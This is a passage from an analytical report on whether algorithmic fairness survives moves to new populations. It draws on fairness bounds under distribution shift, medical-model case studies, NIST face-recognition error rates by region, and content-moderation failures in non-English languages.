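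A deployer can't use the inequality without knowing the disparity in the test at the threshold now in use, having a defensible limit on the shift in every group, and having values for **L**. There is no general recipe for **L**, so in practice one has to know what kind of shift has taken place. For label shift with two groups and demographic parity, the result is simple:

new gap ≤ test gap + *B*(A) × |TPR − FPR of A| + *B*(B) × |TPR − FPR of B|

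Here *B*(A) and *B*(B) are limits on the change in each group's base rate. In the example, the test gap was zero, A's base rate didn't change and B's changed by 0.2. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate is 0.7, so the gap can be at most 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The real gap was 0.31 − 0.17 = 0.14, so the bound is exact in this case.

The limit is less exact for a buyer who knows less. If the bank knew only that either base rate might have moved by up to 0.2, the limit would be 0.28, although the real gap would be zero if both had fallen by the same amount. Chen and colleagues also point out a trade-off. A system that is better at distinguishing defaulters from others has a larger TPR − FPR, so its demographic parity can suffer more when base rates change.

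The actual gap can also fall within the bound when the bound's assumption is false. In the third row of the table, B's false positive rate has changed, which can't happen under label shift, so the bound doesn't apply. But the actual gap is 0.005, far below the bound of 0.14, so a deployer who compared the two numbers would see nothing wrong.

For covariate shift, the limit depends on how much more or less common each kind of input has become. For each group, one divides the new frequency of each kind of input by its old frequency, then calculates the variance of that ratio across the test population. The group adds the square root of *s*(1 − *s*) × variance to the possible gap, where *s* is the share of the group that the system flagged in the test. Suppose that half the applicants in each group are of a kind that becomes 1.5 times as common, and the other half are of a kind that becomes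 half as common. The variance is then 0.25, and with *s* at 0.31 in both groups, the limit on the gap is 0.46. The largest gap that could actually occur is 0.31, which would happen if everyone flagged in one group belonged to the growing half and everyone flagged in the other belonged to the shrinking half. Both figures are too large to reassure a buyer, even though the change in population is not extreme.

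Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on about 1.6 million American census records, using software that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year and comparing women with men. Within the same state, the change from 2014 to 2018 looked mostly like label shift, and the bound on demographic parity was too high but of the right order of magnitude. Between states in the same year, inputs such as race and working hours shifted far more than income did, so they used the covariate bounds. For demographic parity, these were informative only at some thresholds. A foreign buyer is moving a system between places, so if countries differ in the way that American states do, the buyer will need the covariate bound, which is the weaker of the two. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the bounds cannot simply be added together when both kinds of shift occur.

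### From the United States to Colombia, and between wards of one hospital

To study a real change of population, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions from photographs taken for a remote dermatology service in two American states. They tested it on 1,924 further American cases and 1,843 cases from Colombia, counting the model as correct if the right condition was among its first three guesses. In the American test, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points, and the researchers remark that one could reasonably have judged the model fair. In Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

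They then looked for the reason by testing whether each part of the data had changed after allowing for the parts that influence it. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 for the American patients. Among patients of the same age and sex, three conditions differed significantly in frequency. In women over 65, for example, the American data contained more eczema and psoriasis, and the Colombian data more actinic keratosis, a form of sun damage. The photographs also differed among patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. For one type of growth in older women, the typical American case had three photographs and the typical Colombian case had five.

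Group sizes, base rates and inputs had all changed together, which Schrouff and colleagues call a *compound shift*, and neither of their conditions for fairness to carry over held. The change in the photographs is the most damaging to the claim that fairness can be inherited, because equalised odds would have survived if only ages and illnesses had differed. The proof requires that patients of the same group with the same illness produce the same sort of input, and a clinic that takes photographs differently is enough to break that requirement.

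The second case stays within one hospital. Schrouff and colleagues used the records of intensive care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. They trained a model to predict who would stay longer than three days, using 80 percent of the 17,641 patients from general units and keeping the rest for tuning and testing. They then applied the model to 10,442 patients from two heart units. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both populations, but its pattern changed. The model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, and more accurate for them than for others in the heart units, so the similar gap did not show that the same flaw had transferred.

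The researchers then corrected the model in the general units so that it satisfied equalised odds almost perfectly across age groups. This cut the accuracy gap in those units from 7 points to 0.8. In the heart units, the same correction raised the equalised odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. A vendor could have made this correction in good faith and shown a heart unit excellent figures, but the unit would have been better off with the uncorrected model.

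Two moves are too few to show how often fairness fails to carry over, and the researchers may have chosen cases where they expected trouble. With enough data, their method for diagnosing shifts can detect a change, but a buyer can't treat a failure to detect one as evidence that nothing has changed, especially in a small local sample. The method can test only variables recorded in both places. In the hospital, the main difference between the units was the reason for admission, which the data did not include.

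### Estimating the damage in advance

*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) offers a way to calculate, before deployment, the largest fairness violation in any population within a set distance of the test data. It uses the Wasserstein distance, roughly the smallest change to one population's records that would make them match another's. Evaluators don't have to specify the kind of shift, but the buyer still has to choose the distance, and American test data alone can't show how far the Colombian population is from the one tested.

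A different approach uses local records for which nobody knows the outcome. These are often easy to get, since a bank has its applicants' files long before it knows who will repay. But the vendor's data may also lack some outcomes, because a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes a method for estimating a model's performance in a new place when the inputs have shifted and some of the original outcomes are missing in this way. In experiments with healthcare data, its estimates tracked performance after deployment more reliably than those of methods that handle only one of the two problems. The method assumes that the recorded inputs explain which outcomes are missing, and it estimates accuracy rather than fairness. One could presumably repeat the estimate for each group, though each estimate would rest on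 less data.

Even a full set of local results by group needs careful interpretation. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible predictor will usually perform differently for different groups if the groups differ in their inputs or base rates. Suppose software makes errors on 5 percent of people under 60 and 15 percent of people over 60, whatever group they belong to. If 20 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B are over 60, the error rates will be 7 percent for A and 11 percent for B. In a test population where the two groups had the same age mix, their error rates would be equal. Pfohl and colleagues suggest supplementing the ordinary comparison with one that weights the groups to have the same mix of cases.

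The weighted comparison helps to explain a gap, but members of group B still suffer more errors, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. The comparison is useful mainly because it points to a remedy, in this case improving the software for older people. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that if whether people appear in the data depends on their group or outcome, a comparison by group may be invalid without explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. This can be a problem even before the system is used in a new population.

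### Groups that nobody recorded

All of these results start from error rates measured for each group. A rate that carries over perfectly is only as accurate as the original measurement. If a test included 100 people in one group who should not have been flagged, and the software flagged 10 of them, the group's actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. An and colleagues set this problem aside because their proofs are about whole populations, not samples.

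If the test didn't record a group, as with caste in most tests from outside South Asia, there is no rate for that group to start from. The Colombian comparison was by age and sex, so its figures would be the same whether or not the model also did worse on darker skin. In the inequality of Chen and colleagues, the disparity and the lists **L** and **B** have entries only for the groups that the user names, so the result doesn't limit unfairness to anyone else, however small the limits in **B** are.

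An unrecorded group can also undermine the guarantees for the recorded ones. Suppose that a tenth of the people in group A belong to a minority that the tester didn't know about. The software wrongly flags 46 percent of the minority and 6 percent of everyone else in A. Its false positive rate for A as a whole is 10 percent, the same as for group B, so it passes the test. In the new country the minority makes up half of group A, and the false positive rate for A rises to 26 percent. The software treats every individual as it did before, and only the size of a group has changed. The proof that fairness survives such a change doesn't apply here, because it covers only the groups the tester recorded.

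## Face recognition: the same software on faces from different regions

Face recognition offers the most direct test of premise 3, because NIST has run the same software on photographs of people born in more than 20 countries. The results are easy to misread because people use "facial recognition" for two different tasks. *Face matching* software compares two photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. A false match can lead police to stop the wrong person. *Face classification* software estimates a trait, such as gender or age, from one photograph. A wrong age estimate might prevent an adult from buying beer.

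A vendor's good result on either age estimation or face matching is not evidence about the other. In May 2026, NIST results showed that the Slovak company Innovatrics had reduced its errors in guessing the ages of East African men and women, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But a 2023 matching algorithm from the same company confuses two young men from Ghana about 15 times as often as two young men from Poland.

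### Guessing gender

The best-known study of bias in this field, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested software that guesses gender from photographs of faces. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, then ran them through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++. The three systems misjudged the gender of at most 0.8 percent of the lighter-skinned men and between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of the darker-skinned women.

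Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in a 2019 paper. The three companies had released new versions, and errors on darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Face++ and 17 percent for IBM. The first study hadn't covered Amazon or Kairos, a smaller company, and their error rates for the same group were 31 and 22.5 percent. Public criticism seems to have led the named companies to fix what the auditors had measured. But the second test used the same photographs as the first, so it couldn't show whether the improvement extended to other faces.

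In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) tested software from some of the same companies on new faces. Their dataset, FARFACE, has photographs of 6,579 professional cricketers from a sports website. They classed Australia, England, New Zealand and South Africa as "Global North" and Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies as "Global South". They tested three commercial systems and two free ones, Libfaceid and Deepface. The table gives the percentage of people whose gender each system got wrong.

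| | Women, Global North | Women, Global South | Men, worse of the two regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4.6 | 17.9 | 1.2 |
| Microsoft | 3.7 | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| Face++ | 10.3 | 38.8 | 0.7 |
| Libfaceid | 69.8 | 84.8 | 3.0 |
| Deepface | 24.0 | 73.7 | 0.1 |

All five systems did worse on women from the southern teams. Libfaceid's results also show how little an overall score can reveal. It got 87 percent of the photographs right, but 86 percent of them were of men, so a program that always answered "man" would have done nearly as well.

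The researchers also ran the systems on older collections of faces, including a set of portraits of people in India. Microsoft's software made no errors on the Indian portraits, and Amazon's was 98.6 percent accurate. A buyer in Delhi could reasonably have taken those figures as a local test, yet the same products did much worse on the women cricketers. The photographs may explain some of the difference, since sports pictures vary more than portraits. The sample of women from the southern teams was also small, at 369.

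Jaiswal and colleagues then retrained Deepface on just 16 photographs, one man and one woman from each team. On a separate set of 480 photographs, its accuracy rose from 30 to 89 percent for southern women and from 70 to 100 percent for northern women. Its accuracy for men fell from 100 percent to 91 percent in the South and 86 percent in the North, which reversed the bias in the northern group. The researchers suggest that retraining moved the boundary between "man" and "woman", so that the software classified more people as women. Another version, retrained on 32 photographs, was more accurate than the original on all five of the older collections. A buyer can retrain only software it can modify, which excludes the three commercial systems here.

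FARFACE has one photograph per person, so the researchers couldn't test matching. *Gender Shades* didn't test it either, although people often cite it as evidence about police face recognition.

### What NIST measured in 2019

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, made that complaint about how the gender studies were used, and measured face matching itself. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four American government collections: police mugshots, immigration benefit applications, visa applications and border crossings.

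They measured the two error rates that face recognition benchmarks usually report. The *false match rate* (FMR) is how often the software matches photographs of two different people, and the *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person. A gap between groups in either rate violates equalised odds.

To compare countries, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that its false match rate on American mugshots was 0.00003, or about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. It then used the same threshold for 195 billion comparisons of people from seven regions. A buyer abroad does much the same thing by keeping a threshold that the vendor set on American photographs.

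False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. They were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also higher for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for middle-aged people. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. Most of the algorithms therefore failed equalised odds, mainly because of false matches.

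In the American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, so a test on a country's population as a whole can miss high error rates even in a group that has always lived there.

The regional figures require caution. NIST used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and the people in its files had all dealt with the American authorities. Kenyans who apply for American visas may differ from other Kenyans in age, income and ethnic group. The figures also describe particular algorithms, some of them prototypes that no one could buy.

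### Where developers build the software

Psychologists use the term "other-race effect" for people's tendency to recognise faces of their own race more easily than others. In 2011 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues reported a similar effect in face recognition software. They combined the scores of eight algorithms from Western countries into one "Western" algorithm and the scores of five from East Asia into an "East Asian" one, all taken from a 2006 NIST test. At the low false match rates that security systems need, the Western algorithm was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian algorithm on East Asian faces.

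The 2019 tests found a similar pattern. Most algorithms had high false match rates for East Asians, but a number of those developed in China had low ones. Some Chinese algorithms had higher rates for Europeans (Grother, 2022, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*). Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* said the results for Asian developers suggest that more diverse training data can make error rates more equal. This is plausible, because developers probably have more photographs of people from their own region, but the tests didn't examine training data.

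*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports results for an algorithm from the Chinese company CloudWalk, dated December 2020. It falsely matched pairs of Chinese men aged 20 to 35 about once in 76,000 comparisons. For pairs of men of that age from Poland, Mexico, India, Kenya or Nigeria, the rate was between one in 3,500 and one in 5,900. The rates for Poles and Kenyans were roughly similar, and both were far higher than the rate for Chinese men.

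A buyer in Nairobi would therefore not solve the problem by choosing a non-Western vendor. The Chinese algorithm favoured Chinese faces, and Kenya is outside a Chinese vendor's home market just as it is outside a European vendor's. A vendor's location is at best a clue to whose faces were in the training data.

### Results up to 2026

Grother's June 2026 presentation also includes a chart for the 2023 Innovatrics algorithm. The table shows some of the algorithm's false match rates from that chart, for pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from the same country. NIST used the same threshold throughout, set to give one false match in about 33,000 comparisons overall.

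| Country of birth | False match rate | Multiple of the Polish rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 1 |
| China | 1 in 3,900 | 6 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 6 |
| Kenya | 1 in 2,700 | 9 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 9 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 15 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 15 |

Every rate in the table is higher than the overall figure of one in 33,000. The two men in each pair share an age group and country of birth, which makes them harder to tell apart. For a Ghanaian and a Pole, the rate was about one in a million. An overall rate that includes many easy comparisons will therefore be too low for a city where most people come from the same region.

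Young men are also among the groups with the lowest false match rates. With the same algorithm and threshold, the software falsely matched two different Kenyan women aged 20 or under about once in 200 comparisons. For Nigerian women over 65, the rate was once in 72, more than 200 times the rate for young Polish men.

Regional averages can hide groups like these. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which summarises results for each algorithm in a table last updated in March 2025, compares East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with Eastern Europe. Each region's figure is a geometric mean over ten groups (five age bands for each sex), which gives less weight to extreme values than an ordinary average. Suppose nine of a region's ten groups have a false match rate of one in 10,000 and the tenth has one in 100. The ordinary average is about one in 900, but the geometric mean is about one in 6,300. If all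 ten groups in Eastern Europe had a rate of one in 10,000, the ratio between the two regions would be only 1.6, although one group had 100 times the false match rate of the others. The same table also lists the ratio between the worst and best groups, which would reveal the problem.

Some vendors advertise their software as fair. In 2022 the French company Idemia announced that its algorithm had near-identical false match rates for different groups and was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate competitors, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. NIST's results that summer suggested that bias was falling, but Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported that it was hard to tell by how much. "Twice as fair" means little unless the vendor names the measure, because there are so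 many columns to choose from. According to Grother's 2026 slides, false match rates still depend on demographic group for most of the algorithms that developers submit. The slides also describe NIST's benchmarks as neither certification nor procurement.

Many buyers won't find their own country in the results. Grother's chart for Innovatrics covers 22 countries, with five in Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean and none in South America. NIST chose countries with little long-distance immigration so that country of birth would be a reasonable guide to ethnicity. Brazil and Argentina would be poor candidates by that standard, so São Paulo and Buenos Aires have no figure for their own residents.

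### Why the two kinds of error have different causes

The software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores two faces by how similar their lists are. A false non-match happens when two photographs of one person produce lists that are too different, usually because of a bad photograph. NIST's demographics page mentions cameras that underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and cameras not adjusted for very tall or very short people, whose faces then appear at an angle.

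The group with the most false non-matches can change from one camera to another, because these errors depend heavily on how the photograph is taken. In the 2019 tests, black and white Americans had the lowest false non-match rates (FNMR) in police mugshots, which photographers take with a standard set-up. In the lower-quality photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean tended to have higher rates than others. A similar change in inputs prevented equalised odds from carrying over in the Colombian skin study. A low FNMR for dark-skinned people at one airport is therefore weak evidence about another airport with different lighting.

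False matches occur even when both photographs are excellent. According to NIST, they arise mainly because two people's faces are anatomically similar. A group can have higher similarity scores than others, and so more false matches, if the training data included too few of its members. Software trained on few Ghanaian faces may not have learned which details distinguish one Ghanaian from another.

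A buyer can often reduce false non-matches with better lighting and cameras, or by letting people try again. Better photographs won't remove a regional difference in false matches, so the buyer would have to raise the threshold, which causes more false non-matches, or choose another algorithm.

However, bad photographs can make false matches more common. Grother shows that tiny images, such as a face of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high similarity scores for two different people, and that false matches also increase when a head is turned to the side. NIST measured its regional false match rates on good frontal portraits. Street cameras often capture small faces at an angle, so the rates in the table probably understate how often they produce false matches.

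### From one comparison to a search

All the false match rates so far are for a single comparison, such as checking a traveller against a passport. A system that looks for wanted persons compares each face with a whole *gallery*, the set of stored photographs. Each stored photograph is another chance of a false match. If a gallery contains N people and every comparison has the same independent chance of a false match, then:

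chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Here 1 − FMR is the chance that one comparison correctly finds no match, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N comparisons do. With an FMR of 0.00003 and a gallery of 10,000, that chance is about 74 percent, so someone who isn't in the gallery has about a 26 percent chance of setting off an alarm. The table repeats the calculation for groups with an FMR one tenth as high or ten times as high, and for a smaller gallery.

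| False match rate | Gallery of 250 | Gallery of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.07% | 3% |
| 0.00003 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 0.0003 | 7% | 95% |

In the larger gallery, a search almost always produces a false alarm for someone from the worst-off group but rarely for someone from the best-off group. Differences this large between groups are common in NIST's results. When the chance of a false alarm is small, it roughly equals the gallery size (N) times the false match rate (FMR), so a gallery ten times as large produces about ten times as many false alarms.

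The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, which isn't quite true. All the comparisons in one search involve the same face, and some people look like many others. If false matches are concentrated on such people, fewer people will experience a false alarm than the formula predicts, but those who do will experience it repeatedly. Twins and siblings in the gallery also break the assumption.

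The calculation also treats everyone in the gallery as equally likely to match the person searched. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a version for mixed galleries that multiplies the number of people in each group by the false match rate between that group and the searched person's group, then adds up the results. Grother's slides include an example with two groups and no false matches between them. The first group has 20,000 people in the gallery and a false match rate of one in 100,000. The second has 80,000 people and a rate of one in 10 million. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group who aren't in the gallery, there will be about 200 false alarms for the first group and about 8 for the second. The local police decide who is in the gallery and whom to search for, so a vendor's test can't determine how many false alarms each group will have.

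The formula assumes that an algorithm searches by making N separate comparisons and sorting the scores. NIST warns that a "significant minority" of search algorithms work differently, so the formula doesn't apply to them. Some of these adjust the scores to keep the false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows, which also reduces the differences between groups. For algorithms that don't follow the formula, measuring the false alarm rate requires testing real searches.

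NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, reports results from face recognition searches of a gallery of about 350,000 people from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. One algorithm raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. Another algorithm's false alarm rates were never more than three times the rate for East European women.

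NIST cautions that these figures depend on who was in the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If false alarms come mainly from a person's own group and grow in proportion to its size, then by a rough calculation the first algorithm's false alarm rate per comparison was about 60 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 50 times as high for West African women. The West African women had far fewer false alarms than the East Asian women mostly because the gallery held few West African women to match. A Nigerian agency searching a Nigerian gallery would not have that protection.

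### The industry's reply

Two American organisations replied to the 2019 report early in 2020. ITIF, a technology think tank, argued in *The Critics Were Wrong* that the many weak algorithms in NIST's tests had made the results misleading. When NIST set thresholds so that white men had a false match rate of 0.01 percent, more than half of the 17 most accurate algorithms had rates of 0.03 percent or less for black men, Asian men and white women. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, similarly argued in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that one algorithm's false match rate for black women, though ten times the rate for white men, was still only 0.1 percent, or one error in 1,000 comparisons.

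These differences are small when the software makes one comparison per person, but they can become large when it searches a gallery of many faces. With a gallery of 10,000, a false match rate of 0.01 percent produces a false alarm in 63 percent of searches, a rate of 0.03 percent does so in 95 percent, and a rate of 0.1 percent does so in nearly all. The trade group noted that many galleries are small, such as the 250 passengers on a flight. With a gallery of that size, the same rates produce false alarms in 2.5, 7 and 22 percent of searches, so the group's reply is more convincing for boarding gates than for police watchlists.

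An operator with a large gallery would normally raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the lower rate to one in a million and the higher rate to three in a million. A search of a 10,000-person gallery then produces a false alarm 1 percent of the time for one group and 3 percent for the other. The higher threshold narrows the gap to two percentage points but leaves the ratio between the groups unchanged. If 100,000 people from each group pass the cameras, the system produces about 1,000 false alarms for one group and 3,000 for the other.

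Even the ratio between groups may change in practice. ITIF found at least six accurate search algorithms that had more false positives for black men than for white men at one threshold and fewer at another.

The trade group also questioned NIST's data. One of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1 percent for Somalis but 0.07 percent for people from neighbouring Ethiopia, a difference that ethnicity seems unlikely to explain. Errors in the records could be responsible. If one person is recorded under two names, a correct match between the two photographs is counted as false. This is a good reason to distrust the Somali figure, but it can't explain the general pattern. Chinese and Western algorithms ranked the regions differently on the same photographs, and the rankings would have been the same if errors in the records had produced the differences.

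Another argument was that trained staff check the software's suggestions. The trade group said that no face recognition search by American police had ever contributed to a mistaken arrest. Grother's slides show two men whom police in Michigan and New Jersey wrongly arrested after such searches.

Both organisations have better evidence for their claim that large differences aren't inevitable. The 2019 report found no detectable differences in false positives for several developers' search algorithms, and the 2025 results include an algorithm whose rates stayed within a factor of three. ITIF's evidence on search algorithms compares Americans by race and sex, so it isn't enough to reassure a buyer in Accra. But a buyer who picks one of the better algorithms can avoid much of the unfairness that NIST found in the others. To rely on the published result, the buyer has to make sure the vendor installs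 the version NIST tested. Grother and colleagues also advise owners to measure its accuracy on their own photographs.

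## Content moderation on social platforms outside English

Companies such as Facebook and TikTok usually run the content moderation software they build, so no city or ministry has to decide whether to trust a test result from elsewhere. The claim that fairness can be inherited becomes the company's own assumption that rules and software good enough for English will also work in Amharic or Tamil. People who post in those languages have no contract to negotiate and rarely see any test results.

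A moderation system can err by marking harmless content as harmful (*over-flagging*) or by letting harmful content through (*missed harm*). A platform can make both errors in the same language at the same time.

### How a platform moderates

Platforms write rules that ban content such as threats, hate speech and praise for terrorist groups, and use software to check posts against them. Simple filters look for banned words or compare images with known banned ones. A *classifier*, a model trained on posts that people have labelled, scores each new post. Typically, the platform removes a post automatically only if its score is above a high threshold, and sends suspicious posts with lower scores to a human reviewer. Users can report posts that the software missed and appeal the removal of their own. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, a removal can also put a "strike" on the user's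 account, and strikes can make later posts harder to find.

Many moderators work for outsourcing firms. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) interviewed some of them for *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. The study covers Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili, Tamil, and Quechua, a group of indigenous languages in the Andes. Moderators said they had to handle 700 to 1,000 items a day, usually after two weeks of training based on Western examples. Companies use moderators' decisions to train classifiers, so a moderator who misunderstands a dialect can pass the mistake on to the software.

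### Where a system tuned on English goes wrong

A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text or few labelled datasets. Tamil counts as one despite having about 80 million speakers. Much of the Tamil available for training comes from formal sources such as government documents and classical literature, but people online write a spoken form of the language, often in Latin letters and mixed with English. North Africans also write Arabic in Latin letters and mix it with other languages. Young Kenyans use Sheng, a variety of Kiswahili whose vocabulary changes quickly.

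A word's meaning can vary within one country. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) note in *AfriHate* that *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Similar spellings can also mislead classifiers. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) found that a classifier trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to Nigerian tweets containing a Hausa phrase for "How are you", because one word in the phrase looks like an American slur for Jews.

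Some groups have reclaimed insults, as many gay people have done with "queer", and people often quote abuse to complain about it. One user told Elswah and colleagues that a platform left up abusive messages despite repeated reports, then took down the user's screenshots of them. Other users disguise what they write to get past the filters, for instance by using a watermelon emoji for Palestine or putting spaces between Tamil characters. Some Quechua speakers post in Quechua what they expect a platform to remove in Spanish.

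The rules may also omit local kinds of harm. Tamil users complained that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because the American rules didn't mention caste. Meta's published rules do mention it, so the problem on Facebook may be enforcement.

Human reviewers don't necessarily correct these errors. A Tunisian moderator might have to review posts from the Gulf, in a less familiar dialect. Kenyans do most of the Kiswahili moderation, including for Tanzania, partly because outsourcing firms want to avoid visa problems. Some Tamil moderators reviewed posts that software had translated into English, and nobody told them the original language. A company representative said the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish before reviewing them.

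Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts working on the same four languages for *Think Outside the Data*, and point to social and political causes as well as a shortage of data. Researchers have built datasets and tools for these languages, but few companies seem to use them, according to Elswah and colleagues.

### Myanmar and Ethiopia

The best-known failure was in Myanmar, where an army campaign that began in August 2017 drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. UN investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred. Reuters reported the same year that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 spoke Burmese. It also found that Facebook's translation tool had turned a call to kill Muslims into an English sentence about a rainbow. Facebook later accepted that it hadn't done enough to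 stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

Facebook over-flagged Burmese posts as well. *Kalar* is an insult for Muslims, but it also appears in many harmless Burmese words. The company decided to remove the word only when people used it as an attack. In June 2017 Richard Allan, a Facebook vice-president, admitted that the company had struggled to enforce this policy correctly, mainly because it had trouble understanding the context.

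Civil war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 showed that Facebook had lacked hate speech classifiers for Amharic and Oromo, two of the country's main languages. Facebook said it had since added them. Abrham Meareg, who is suing Meta in Kenya, argues that Facebook posts led to the murder of his father, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, in November 2021. He says he reported the posts before the killing. In April 2025 a Kenyan court ruled that it could hear the case.

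Elswah and colleagues list both conflicts among the cases where poor moderation led to violence. Nobody knows how much of the violence better moderation would have prevented, since armies and militias had other ways to spread hatred. Facebook had no Amharic classifier, however, and an English test score could not have shown that.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

After the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed moderation decisions, recommended an independent review of whether the company had treated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022. The reviewers saw internal data and interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions.

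BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language in Israel and Palestine. Meta's systems also detected potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones. BSR attributed this largely to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and to its rules on dangerous organisations, which drew on American terrorism law and made no exception for praising Hamas's actions as the government of Gaza.

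Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers in the weeks before the fighting, so it seems to have missed more harmful posts in Hebrew than in Arabic. Arabic speakers had more of their harmless posts removed, while the targets of Hebrew incitement had less protection.

BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because reviewers who didn't know the dialect had helped create the training data. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke another dialect. On peak days cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta didn't have enough reviewers in either Arabic or Hebrew.

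In one of the worst errors, a worker at an outsourcing firm added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from an American government list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade. This hid the hashtag from search results days after Israeli police had entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites and the subject of many of the posts. Users whose posts were wrongly removed also received strikes, which stayed on their accounts unless they appealed.

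The review can't show how much the error rates differed, because the number of wrongful removals per user is not a false positive rate. BSR also could not say what removal rates would have been right, because no one knew how many posts in each language broke the rules.

BSR found no intentional bias at Meta but several instances of unintentional bias. Human Rights Watch (2022) and other groups welcomed the review but called Meta's censorship of Palestinian voices "constant and deliberate". Whatever the motive, Meta's system worked differently in two languages, which is enough to show that a system's fairness in one language can't be assumed from its vendor's record in another.

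In a final update, Meta (2025) reported that it had fully carried out 16 of the 21 recommendations. In November 2024, three and a half years after the fighting, it introduced a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. It decided not to measure how common hate speech is against each protected group, because it gave other work priority. Without these figures, Meta can't tell whether antisemitic or Islamophobic posts are becoming more common. The company said the update did not imply that it accepted any of the review's findings.

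### What users in ten countries reported

The four-language study also included a survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries, alongside interviews with 69 experts and four round tables with 39 computer scientists and language specialists. About 41 percent of the users said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The figure was 58 percent for the Tamil group, 42 percent for Quechua, 41 percent for Maghrebi Arabic and 22 percent for Kiswahili. About two-thirds of the Tamil users whose content had been removed or restricted thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions. Affected users in the Kiswahili group most often thought they had broken the rules.

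These figures describe experiences and suspicions, since nobody checked whether the removals were correct. Local partner organisations distributed the survey, so it may have reached an unusual number of activists. The survey also had no English-speaking comparison group. The interviews are stronger evidence, because moderators and company staff described practices, such as reviewing content through machine translation, that would predictably cause errors.

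### Why precision falls on real posts

To learn how often a classifier is wrong, researchers have to run it on posts whose correct labels are known. Hateful posts are rare, so researchers usually build test sets by searching for posts with suspicious words. About 31 percent of the posts in a typical English test set are hateful, while the share in a random sample of tweets is usually below 1 percent.

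This difference alone can sharply reduce a classifier's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a classifier flags 80 percent of hateful posts and 5 percent of the rest. The table shows the results for 100,000 posts each from a test set in which 30 percent of posts are hateful, from Indian Twitter, where random samples suggest that 1.7 percent are, and from Kenyan Twitter, where they suggest that 0.2 percent are.

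| | Hateful posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 30,000 | 24,000 | 3,500 | 87% |
| Indian tweets | 1,700 | 1,360 | 4,915 | 22% |
| Kenyan tweets | 200 | 160 | 4,990 | 3% |

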